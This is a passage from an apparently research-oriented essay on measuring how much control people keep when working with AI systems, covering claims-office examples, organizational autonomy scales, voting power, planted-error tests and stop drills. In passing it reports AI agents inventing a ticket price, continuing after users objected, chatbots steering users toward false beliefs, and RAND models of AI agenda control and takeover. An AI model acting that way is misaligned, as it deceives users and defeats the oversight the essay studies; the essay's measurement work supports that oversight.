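Decisions that the user merely accepts are the hardest to attribute. In Anthropic's February data, Claude's most common reason for stopping to consult the user was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). If Claude recommends one approach and the user agrees, even a perfect reader couldn't always tell whether the user was deferring to Claude, because the transcript doesn't show what the user would have decided alone.

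A share of decisions also gives each decision the same weight. Suppose someone asks an agent to build an online shop. The user chooses the colours, the page titles and five other details, while the agent decides where to store card numbers, who can see them and how refunds work. The user's share of the planning decisions is 70%. If the model listed the refund rules as three decisions instead of one, the share would fall to 58%, even though the session was the same.

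Weighting decisions by importance would help, but the weights would be unreliable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the damage from breakdowns between developers and agents in 20,574 coding sessions. In a sample of 100 breakdowns, the model's rating matched the final rating of two experts 64% of the time. The experts had initially agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

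People who make a low share of the execution decisions haven't necessarily lost control, either. An instruction from a user whom the model rated as an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions rated intermediate or higher had firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. People who delegated more actions per instruction therefore tended to achieve more of what they set out to do. The measures of expertise and success aren't fully independent, because the model inferred both from the same transcripts.

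### Rating conversations for distorted judgement

People may also lose control when they use a chatbot to decide what to believe or do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI leads someone towards false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
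- **Value judgement distortion:** someone relies on the AI to decide what is right or wrong, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** someone hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the AI wrote it.

The study mainly measures the *potential* for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did afterwards. An AI-written message, for example, may express exactly what its sender meant. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, whose expertise and control over access to medicine create the potential to disempower a patient. Whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest as the patient sees it.

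A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For moderate or severe ratings, the larger model also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as actions based on a false belief or regret about following the AI's advice. The rates for severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

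| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rate for action distortion is slightly higher in the last column because that column includes conversations with moderate potential. The column probably understates how often distortion occurs, because people may not recognise it or may never return to tell the chatbot about their regret.

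These rates may look more precise than the ratings behind them. The model came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small error rates. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe, half of the apparent cases of severe reality distortion would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say their approach gives a broad picture, not high-precision estimates.

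Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

To study change over time, the researchers used over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Risky topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics doesn't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have led to fewer ratings about simple failures, leaving other conversations as a larger share of the sample. The study can't separate these explanations from a real increase in distortion.

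Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval fell below average where there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. A satisfaction score would therefore not identify users who had been misled without realising it.

Of the three questions about control, this study comes closest to addressing attainment, because it examines whether people's actions match their values. But it has to infer those values from a single conversation. It also doesn't measure options, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities, so someone can be disempowered in one situation without losing the ability to act differently. The method would also transfer poorly to a claims office, because an officer who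 silently accepts every recommended denial expresses no regret for a model to detect.

### Latency, edits, rejections and turn length

Some researchers want to use simpler indicators to check whether reviewers actually consider what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes five levels of autonomy for agents in financial firms. At one level, a person approves every material action. An agent qualifies for that level only if its log shows that reviewers take time over approvals, sometimes edit the proposals and sometimes reject them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the firm has to classify the agent as more autonomous, even if the agent's settings require approval.

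This is better than relying on the formal rule, but each indicator answers only part of the question.

| Indicator | What it could help to answer | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval latency | Options: did the person have time to consider an alternative? | Length of the file, interruptions, practice, reading done earlier |
| Edit rate | Influence: did the person change the result? | Quality of the AI's work, personal style, effort needed to edit |
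| Rejection rate | Influence: did the person block a proposal? | Quality of the proposals, mix of cases, which proposals need approval |
| Turn length | None of the three on its own | Speed of the model, size of the task, agents working in parallel |

None of these measures attainment, because they don't record what the person wanted.

*Approval latency*, the time between a request and its approval, is most informative when it is very short. If an officer opens a 500-word file for the first time and approves the recommendation three seconds later, she hasn't read it. A ten-minute latency is harder to interpret, because she may have been studying the file or doing something else. An average can hide very fast approvals. If half of an office's approvals take two seconds and half take 118, the average is one minute.

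Wu and colleagues faced a similar problem with their survey, because some respondents had probably clicked through it carelessly. Completion times for respondents recruited through social media and referrals formed two overlapping groups, and a statistical model put the dividing line at about 13 minutes. The researchers excluded the faster responses. An office could look for two such groups among its approval times, but it would have to analyse each kind of claim separately, because the fast group might just contain the easy claims.

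In software, the equivalent of an edit rate is the share of an agent's code that users keep. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into the saved version. The share was 65.0% when the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code and 55.9% when the user also wrote some of it. The higher figure could mean that the agent's code was better or that users checked it less. A security scan gives some support to the second explanation. Sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the code introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in sessions where the user also wrote some, but the projects may have differed in other ways.

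The share of surviving code was only 44.3% in the April release of the dataset. By September, however, the dataset had grown from 205 to 707 software projects, and Claude Code's share of the sessions had fallen from 85% to 69%. The increase in surviving code may therefore reflect different users and agents, as well as better code or less checking. Sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely are often missing from the data, which makes agents look more successful than they were.

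Rejections can be just as hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only if the developer objects in the chat, so they miss cases where developers silently discard the agent's work or fix it themselves. The rate of breakdowns they measured fell over time, possibly because the agents improved, but possibly also because developers noticed fewer errors or stopped complaining about them. A recorded rejection may also leave the outcome unchanged, as with the reversed overrides in period C. For example, a user may refuse one command and the agent may then achieve the same result with another.

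Turn length is the weakest of the four indicators. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Turns may be getting longer because users trust the agent with more or because the tasks are bigger. Anthropic also offers a setting that generates text 2.5 times as fast. If turn length depended only on the speed of text generation, this setting would shorten a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes without giving anyone more control.

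An analyst who wants to infer a user's options from turn length would also have to know what the agent can do during a turn and whether the user can undo it. A user can discard a draft that took an agent 45 minutes to write, but may be unable to recover a payment that it sent in two seconds.

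## How organizational research measures autonomy and authority

Organizational researchers studied control at work long before AI systems kept logs, mostly by asking people about it. Questionnaires can capture things that logs leave out, such as whether an officer felt free to disagree, but they are also subject to kinds of error that cannot occur in logs.

### How much say each group has

Tannenbaum (1962), in *Control in Organizations*, describes an instrument now known as the *control graph*. Employees rate how much influence each level of their organisation has over what goes on, usually on a five-point scale. The researcher then plots the average rating for each level. The slope of the line shows how control is distributed, and its height shows the total amount.

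Tannenbaum's main point is that the total amount of control in an organization can change, so workers can gain influence without supervisors losing it, though managers often assume otherwise. When a supervisor and staff ignore each other, both have little influence. In 31 departments of one service company, employees in the most productive third gave workers, supervisors and managers higher influence ratings than employees in the least productive third did. But a study of 30 car dealerships found no link between total control and performance.

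In an early study of automation, Mann and Hoffman asked workers in two power plants to rate each level's influence.

| Level | Older plant | Highly automated plant |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2.64 | 3.12 |
| Foremen | 2.42 | 3.51 |
| Front office | 4.56 | 4.48 |

Workers in the automated plant rated their own influence 18% higher, but their share of total influence was almost the same, at 28% compared with 27%. An analyst who looked only at shares would have missed most of the difference. The study doesn't show that automation caused the difference, because the jobs there also required more knowledge.

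A claims office could add its AI system to the graph as another level. The method has only one question per level, so researchers can't check whether answers to several questions agree, but they can check whether different groups of respondents agree. For example, supervisors at the power plants agreed with the workers that there was more control in the new plant.

### Scales of job autonomy

Most later questionnaires have several questions about the respondent's own job. Researchers usually report their reliability as *coefficient alpha*, which is near 1 when people who score high on one question also score high on the others. For k standardised questions with an average correlation of r,

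α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Hackman and Oldham's Job Diagnostic Survey (1975) has three questions on autonomy. Morgeson and Humphrey considered such measures incomplete and developed a longer one, *The Work Design Questionnaire (WDQ)*, which they tested on 540 people in 243 jobs. It has separate scales for autonomy over schedules, decisions and methods. Robert Karasek's *decision latitude* (1979) combines authority over decisions with the chance to use and develop skills. Karasek found the most mental strain in jobs with heavy demands and little latitude.

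These scales all rely on respondents' judgement. Spector and Fox (2003) tried to reduce this subjectivity by asking how often particular things happen, and *Factual Autonomy Scale FAS* summarises the results.

| Scale | Sample item, some reworded | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Job Diagnostic Survey, autonomy | How far does your job let you decide how to do the work? | 0.66 |
| Work Design Questionnaire, three autonomy scales | I can make my own decisions about my work schedule. | 0.85–0.88 |
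| Karasek's questionnaire | My job allows me to make a lot of decisions on my own. | About 0.74, averaged over all its scales |
| Factual Autonomy Scale | How often do you have to ask permission to take a rest break? | 0.81–0.87 |

Alpha rises with the number of questions when their average correlation stays the same. An alpha of 0.66 from three questions implies an average correlation of 0.39 between them. Ten questions with that correlation would give an alpha of 0.87, the top of the range for the ten-item Factual Autonomy Scale. The scale's higher alpha therefore comes from its length, not from closer agreement between its questions.

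Alpha also can't show whether the answers are true. In period C of the claims office, officers who don't know that software reverses half of their overrides could give very consistent answers that are all wrong.

Workers' answers on the factual scale matched their coworkers' and supervisors' answers more closely than answers to the Job Diagnostic Survey did, which is better evidence for the scale. They also correlated less strongly with job satisfaction, which suggests that mood affected them less. But the scale measures control by other people, so an officer who never needs anyone's permission would score as highly autonomous even if she felt unable to depart from the AI's recommendations.

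### Who has the last word

Another approach is to ask who in an organization is entitled to decide. In the Aston studies, researchers went through a list of 37 recurring decisions with senior managers. For each decision, they asked who was the last person who had to agree before anyone could act. The higher that person's level, the higher the organization's centralization score. Pugh, Hickson and colleagues concluded in 1968 that concentration of authority was one of four basic dimensions of organizational structure.

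Researchers disagree about how far to trust such scores. Dewar, Whetten and Boje (1977), in *An Examination of the Reliability and Validity of the Aiken and Hage Scales*, prefer surveys of many employees, citing evidence that they are more reliable than interviews with a few key informants. *Research Note: Some Problems with Measurement of Macro-organizational Structure*, which applied the Aston methods to 45 British electrical engineering companies, warns that shortened scales may reflect only patterns in the original sample. A claims office that chose five convenient decisions from the 37 therefore couldn't assume that its scale was as reliable as the original.

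Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, built a shorter index from telephone interviews with plant managers at about 4,000 manufacturers in 12 countries. Interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and how far the plant made its own decisions about hiring, new products and sales. The index averages the four standardised answers. When a second interviewer questioned another plant manager at the same firm, the two scores correlated at about 0.5. This is reliable enough to compare averages across many firms, but a difference between two individual firms could easily be noise.

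Centralization has several meanings. *A Comparison of Centralization/Decentralization of Decision-Making Concepts and Measures* (Carter and Cullen, 1984) distinguishes perspectives based on hierarchy, concentration and participation. AI can decentralize decisions by one of these measures while centralizing them by another. Suppose an AI system lets junior officers settle claims that used to go to a manager, and the office then cuts its officers from ten to two. Decisions have moved down the hierarchy, but fewer people make them.

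*A Research Note* (Marsh, 1992) used the Aston scale to study 48 Japanese manufacturers and found that those with more automation had more centralized authority. The power plant workers, however, associated automation with more influence for themselves. Both results can be right, because a worker may need a manager's approval and still strongly influence what the manager approves.

Dewar and his coauthors remark that making a decision may not indicate power unless somebody checks that it was carried out. Officers in period C make the last human decision on every claim, but the software reverses half of their overrides.

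### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide (*formal authority*) from effective control over decisions (*real authority*). In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project, but if only her subordinate knows which project is best, she approves the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are similar enough.

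The same reasoning applies to an officer and an AI system. Let E be the probability that the officer learns enough from the file to decide for herself, and e the probability that the AI has a useful recommendation. The AI then has real authority over a fraction (1 − E)e of claims, although the officer keeps formal authority over all of them. If E is 20% and e is 95%, the officer effectively decides 20% of claims and the AI 76%, and neither has a good basis for deciding the other 4%.

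The model also explains why real authority can shift without anyone taking it away. Let α be the probability that the AI's preferred option is also best for the officer. If she doesn't study the file, she gets a good result with probability αe, so her gain from studying it is proportional to

1 − αe

When α is 0.9, raising e from 50% to 95% reduces the gain from reading the file by about three quarters, from 0.55 to 0.145. A better AI therefore gives her less reason to read the file, and a heavier workload makes reading it harder. If she overestimates how well the AI's aims match her own, she will read less than she should.

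A log that names the officer who approved a claim records formal authority. To estimate real authority, the office would need to know how often she understood the claim well enough to reach her own decision. It could ask about this for the same random sample of claims that attainment measures require.

### Influence that leaves no trace

Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, gives an intuitive definition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl also expresses the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

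M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

If someone on a street corner silently orders drivers to keep to the correct side of the road, M is zero because they would have done so anyway. A police officer who waves drivers into a side street has a large M. If the probabilities are causal, M is calculated in the same way as the effect of advice in the claims office.

Dahl tried to rank US senators' influence by comparing how often the Senate passed measures a senator supported with how often it passed measures the senator opposed. A senator who always guessed the majority's view correctly and voted with it would have ranked first, even though the Senate would have been influencing the senator. An officer who copies every recommendation can look influential for the same reason.

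People may also influence a decision without doing anything, because others know what they want, or fear what they might do, and adjust in advance. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of *anticipated reactions*. For example, after a manager has criticised a few overrides, officers may stop making them.

Software can also anticipate how people will react to its instructions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packers in Alibaba warehouses, who departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages. The researchers built a version that predicted when a packer would switch to a larger box and adjusted its instructions accordingly. In a randomised trial, packers switched to larger boxes for 23.8% of the targeted packages with the new version and 29.5% without it. They overrode the software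 less often because its instructions already took their expected behaviour into account, so the drop in overrides does not show that they had lost influence.

Overrides at the claims office could have dropped in period B for a similar reason. If developers had retrained the AI on the officers' overrides from period A, the officers' judgement might now affect every recommendation. But the log could look the same if officers had stopped overriding because they expected trouble from a manager.

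Jack Nagel proposed a remedy in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), which defines power as a causal relation between a person's preferences and the outcome. This definition covers anticipated reactions because it doesn't require the person to act. It is close to goal revelation, except that goal revelation doesn't treat it as a failure when a preference leads to the wrong result. An office could test for this kind of power by checking whether a change in the officers' standards leads to different AI recommendations several months later. Hiding today's recommendations wouldn't reveal any such influence, because it would have occurred before the AI produced them.

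### Voting power and decisive coalitions

Some decisions belong to a group, such as a panel that hears appeals against refused claims. A *voting-power index* measures how much each member's vote matters under the panel's rules. The Penrose–Banzhaf index is the probability that a member's vote would decide the outcome if every other member voted by independent coin toss.

On a five-member majority panel, a member is decisive when the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of their 16 possible combinations of votes, so each member's index is 0.375.

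Now suppose two of the seats go to copies of one AI system, which always vote the same way. A human member is decisive only if the other two humans both vote against the AI pair, which happens with probability 0.25. The pair is decisive unless all three humans agree, so its index is 0.75. Each human still has one vote in five, but her index has fallen by a third, from 0.375 to 0.25. This loss comes entirely from the copies voting together, since each human's index would still be 0.375 if the two AI members voted independently.

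The size of the loss depends on the index. In Shapley and Shubik's 1954 index, members join a coalition in random order, and the one who turns it into a majority gets the credit. By this measure, each human's score falls from 1/5 to 1/6, and the AI pair gets 1/2. Neither index describes how the members actually vote. If the AI nearly always agreed with two of the humans, the third would be decisive much less often than 25% of the time.

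Moon and Boudreaux's RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), applies related ideas to whole societies. It describes decisions in terms of *decisive coalitions*, groups that can settle a matter if their members agree. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

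The appeals panel has ten minimal coalitions, each with three of the five seats. When AI copies take two seats, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same, but only one is entirely human, so the composition metric changes. However, six of the ten include one AI copy without the other, and these can't form if the copies always vote together. The written rules don't show whether they do, so an analyst also needs records of how members voted.

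Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people could lose collective control. In human disenfranchisement, organisations remove humans from decisions. In AI enfranchisement, organisations give AI systems decision-making power of their own. The panel illustrates both. AI systems may also gain *agenda control* by shaping which options reach the people who decide. If an AI reduces ten possible settlements to two before five humans vote, each human's voting power is still 0.375, but the panel can no longer choose any of the other eight.

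In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible because people don't know about the options that the AI excluded. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI handles. These trends could reveal growing dependence, but override rates don't show whether the AI left out an option. To find omitted options, the office would have to log what the AI discarded or have people list options themselves for a sample of cases. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

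The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and Moon and Boudreaux treat this as a point of irreversibility. By itself, the condition doesn't show that AI is in control, because a company whose human owner decides everything also meets it. Whether a loss of control is irreversible depends on facts outside the voting rules, so the report recommends assessing whether organisations still have the expertise to take decisions back.

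### What surveys and field studies have found

Several large surveys measure how widely employers use software to manage people. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025) reports an OECD survey of over 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. About 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% on average in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The respondents were managers, who often thought the tools improved their decisions but also worried about unclear accountability and logic that was hard to follow. A survey for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre covered more than 70,000 workers in the EU in 2024 and 2025, and about a quarter said that software automatically allocated their working time. These figures don't measure how much discretion workers lost to the tools.

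A loss of autonomy is easier to detect when researchers repeat the same questions over time. Britain's Skills and Employment Survey measures how much influence workers have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and to what standard. The share reporting high discretion fell from 62% in 1992 to 34% in 2024, an average of almost one percentage point a year. Earlier rounds had already recorded a marked decline by 2001, two decades before ChatGPT, so much of the fall had other causes. If an office introduced AI in 2023 and its share fell by two points over the next two years, the fall might only reflect the existing trend.

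Field studies can come closer to measuring the effect of a particular system. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions, and on average they resolved 15% more issues per hour with it. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before its introduction, which suggests they had learned from it. But the company's measures of speed and quality don't show whether agents handled issues as they thought best.

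Interviews can explore that question, though with far fewer people. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a Google-funded study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Participants recorded video diaries and then gave two-hour interviews at home or at work. The researchers interviewed 12 of them again later.

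Most participants felt AI had made them more capable. They described gains in completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer felt better able to navigate or shape institutions, and participants generally didn't think AI helped them influence the labour market, government or technology. Elsa, a German actor, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society.

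These feelings often persisted after serious failures. A chatbot promised one business owner, Rhonda, a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it and said AI had helped her go from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Some participants with little confidence in their own judgement deferred more to the chatbot. One of them, Lila, repeatedly revised work emails with it and then blamed herself for wasting time.

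Beacock and colleagues warn that perceived gains may be illusory or come with a loss of skills that people need later. The sample probably favours positive reports, because people who felt that chatbots made them less capable had less reason to become daily users. The study took place in 2025, when most participants used chatbots rather than agents that act for them.

### Comparing answers with logs

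If the same person reports both their autonomy and their job satisfaction, anything that affects how they answer questions can create a correlation between the two answers, which is called *shared-method bias*. Suppose mood accounts for 30% of the variation in each answer, and autonomy and satisfaction are otherwise unrelated. The answers will still have a correlation of 0.3. Logs can help because an officer's mood on the day of the survey doesn't affect how many of last month's overrides stood.

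Answers can also change because people's expectations do. Tannenbaum describes an experiment in which about 200 office clerks gained the power to decide matters such as work assignments, holidays and overtime. They became more satisfied with their control but less satisfied with what they had accomplished by the end of the day, probably because they expected more of themselves. AI may instead lower expectations. Officers who have never worked without AI recommendations may report plenty of autonomy in a job their predecessors would have found restrictive.

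Researchers can correct for this by having everyone rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people. Gary King and colleagues (2004) did this with a question about how much say citizens have in government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, but they also rated the imaginary citizens as having more say, and adjusting for that difference reversed the ranking. A claims office could describe the same few fictional officers in each year's survey and check whether staff ratings of them changed.

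What people know about a system can also affect how much control they think they have. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants chatted for a month with an AI companion called Day. The researchers then explained in stages how Day's programming had shaped the conversations, to see how participants' views of who had been in control changed. An office could similarly ask officers about their influence before and after telling them what had happened to their overrides.

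The following table shows how a well-designed anonymous survey and a log of final outcomes would differ for some possible changes in the claims office.

| Change | Survey of officers | Log with final outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Software secretly reverses overrides | Misses it | Detects it if officers override often enough |
| Officers lack time to justify overrides | Can detect it | Shows fewer overrides but not why |
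| Officers fear a manager's criticism | Can detect it if they trust the survey | Shows fewer overrides but not why |
| The AI stops offering an option | Detects it only if officers remember the option | Detects it only if the log lists the options offered |
| Officers adopt the AI's judgement without noticing | Misses it | Misses it |

Claims officers seldom get the constant feedback that helped students in the lab judge their own contribution. Their answers about time pressure or fear of a manager, which they experience directly, are therefore more reliable than their answers about how much the AI has influenced them.

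## Testing whether a measure tracks control

An insurer can check a fraud score against the results of later investigations, but it can't check a measure of control this way because it has no record of how much control its officers actually had. Logs and surveys are both indirect evidence, and when they disagree, the insurer has no third record to resolve the disagreement.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses other qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, which school districts infer from pupils' test scores. Researchers who measure such qualities collect several kinds of evidence that a measure is *valid*, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree.

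A measure should also give similar results when nothing has changed. One New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, but anyone's teaching is unlikely to change that much in a year. A claims office can test its measure by comparing results from two consecutive weeks with the same software, staff and kinds of claims.

### Four kinds of validity

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers everything that the concept includes. The override rate has low content validity as a measure of control because it doesn't show whether the overrides stand. Before choosing a measure, the office has to decide whether control means options, influence or attainment. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes about formulas for fairness are often disputes about what fairness is, and the same can happen with control. Using the same data for period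 B, an analyst who relies on capacity reports no loss and one who relies on realised influence reports a large loss, because they define control differently.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, and compared each person's earlier and later reviews. Three possible signs of scrutiny moved in different directions:

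- Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, which suggests less scrutiny.
- Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth, which also suggests less.
- The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which would suggest more scrutiny if people spent that time reading.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had a growing backlog and were approving by habit. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code could produce the same pattern, since reviewers would approve more of it and have less to comment on, and the study did not directly measure code quality.

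Agreement between two measures can also give a false sense of security if nobody has validated either one, as Jacobs and Wallach warn. For example, realised influence and the human share are identical in periods A and B only because their formulas reduce to the same calculation when every override stands.

*Discriminant validity* means that a measure doesn't mainly track something other than what it is meant to measure. An override rate, for example, might mainly track the AI's accuracy. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a test of whether a measure predicts outcomes of the intended concept better than outcomes of a rival one. Suppose that across 20 offices, the override rate had a correlation of 0.6 with the AI's error rate and 0.2 with how often officers could stop a bad payment in a drill. The override rate would then be a better measure of the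 AI's accuracy than of the officers' ability to stop bad payments. Statistical theory doesn't supply a threshold for failing this test, so an office should set one in advance.

A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts something relevant that isn't part of its own calculation. If capacity measures what officers can do, offices that score high on capacity in March should cope better when the AI breaks down in June. Predictive validity is the most useful evidence for testing a measure of control, because an office can create the events that the measure should predict.

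### Simulations with known answers

In a simulated claims office, the programmer sets how often overrides stand and how easily officers defer to advice. An analyst who sees only the resulting log then calculates the measure, and the programmer compares it with the settings. A good estimate of capacity should distinguish between simulated versions of periods A and C.

A simulation can also prove that a measure must fail. If a programmer simulates one office whose officers agree with the AI and another whose officers defer to it, and the two offices produce identical logs, no score calculated from the logs alone can distinguish the offices.

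Passing a simulation shows that a measure is calculated as defined, but not that it tracks control. Douer and Meyer's laboratory test of the human share has the same limit. In that test, weak participants working with a strong system had a larger share than a perfectly rational person would have had, and made worse decisions as a result.

### Planted errors

An office can test whether its reviewers notice mistakes by planting some. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically giving reviewers proposed actions that are materially wrong, and intercepting those actions before they do harm. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, suggests a similar "mystery shopping" exercise with deliberately misleading information.

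Several studies indicate what catch rates to expect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which journal reviewers read papers containing major errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge answers that an AI agent had found by browsing the web.

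| Reviewers | Errors to find | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| 203 journal reviewers | Ten major errors | About a third |
| 522 journal reviewers | Nine major errors | 29% |
| Experts checking AI ratings | Planted wrong ratings | 44% |
| Employees checking a web agent | Wrong answers | 39–65%, depending on the display |

The groups can't be ranked because the errors they faced differed too much, but no group came close to catching every error. Anthropic's paid testers did worse than any of these groups, catching 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

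A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. If claims officers objected at the same rates as these experts and 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, they would object to 22 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones, so fewer than one in five of their objections would be correct.

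People can also notice an error without correcting it. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent had to compare the cost of aquarium tickets for a family. For six participants, it couldn't find the youth price and made one up. Three of them noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's. They did so in 17% of cases when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong, so a log of revisions would hardly have shown which errors they had spotted. An office should record whether the officer objected and, separately, whether the final decision on the claim was correct.

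The catch rate depends largely on which errors are planted. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off, so an office could nearly double its catch rate by planting bigger mistakes. Missing information may be especially hard to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71 errors and all the tools together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. People may miss different kinds of errors than AI tools do, but a claims office should still remove a document from some files as well as alter figures in others. It should then keep the same mix of errors from one period to the next.

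Reviewers should also work under their normal conditions during a test. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking AI-written drafts could look up lines in company accounts. It caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but an officer who gets ten minutes for a test file and two for a real one will probably do better on the test. Officers should know that tests happen but not which files are tests.

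Speed and confidence can't replace the catch rate. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, the participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Stopping the system and taking over

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding things that human oversight may achieve. People may take over when the AI fails, detect its individual errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. An office can test detection by planting errors, but it has to hold drills to test takeover.

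In a stop drill, an officer learns that a batch of test payments is wrong and tries to halt it. The office records how long this takes and how many payments go out first. In a takeover drill, the office switches the AI off for an afternoon to test whether staff can process claims without it. The ICO recommends having a manual or partly manual alternative and agreeing how long it would have to be used while developers fix the system.

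There is less published evidence on takeovers than on error detection. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures between people and AI agents. In 60 cases, there was no timely chance to intervene, and in 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person didn't restore control. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on or went further after the user had objected. These figures don't give the probability that an attempt to stop an agent will fail, because a collection of failures leaves out the attempts that worked. They do show that a drill has to continue until the system has stopped, not just until the officer presses the button.

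The timing of a drill matters too. *When to Intervene?* (2026) provides 1,259 records of agents at work, with notes on when each error began, when it became recognisable and whether the agent recovered by itself. If an AI misreads a claim at 10:00, the mistake first appears on a screen at 15:00 and the payment leaves at 18:00, the officer has only three hours to act. If the AI corrects the mistake itself at 16:00, stopping it at 17:00 achieves nothing.

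Counting takeovers in ordinary work wouldn't answer the same question as a drill, where everyone has the same reason to intervene. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) finds that people take over because an agent has made a mistake or is stuck, because they hadn't fully stated what they wanted, or as a precaution. A rise in takeovers could therefore mean that the agent got worse.

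If a drill fails, the office should find out which condition was not met by checking the ones Gaube and colleagues list, in order. The officer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that still works at that point. Channel capacity mainly measures the last condition, so an office could have a full bit of capacity and still fail every drill.

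### Asking the officers

An interviewer can pick logged claims at random and ask the officer, within a day, what she wanted to do and whether she felt free to do it. The interviewer shouldn't know the log's score, so that the questions don't lead her towards it. If officers with low realised influence also say they often gave way, the log measure gains some support.

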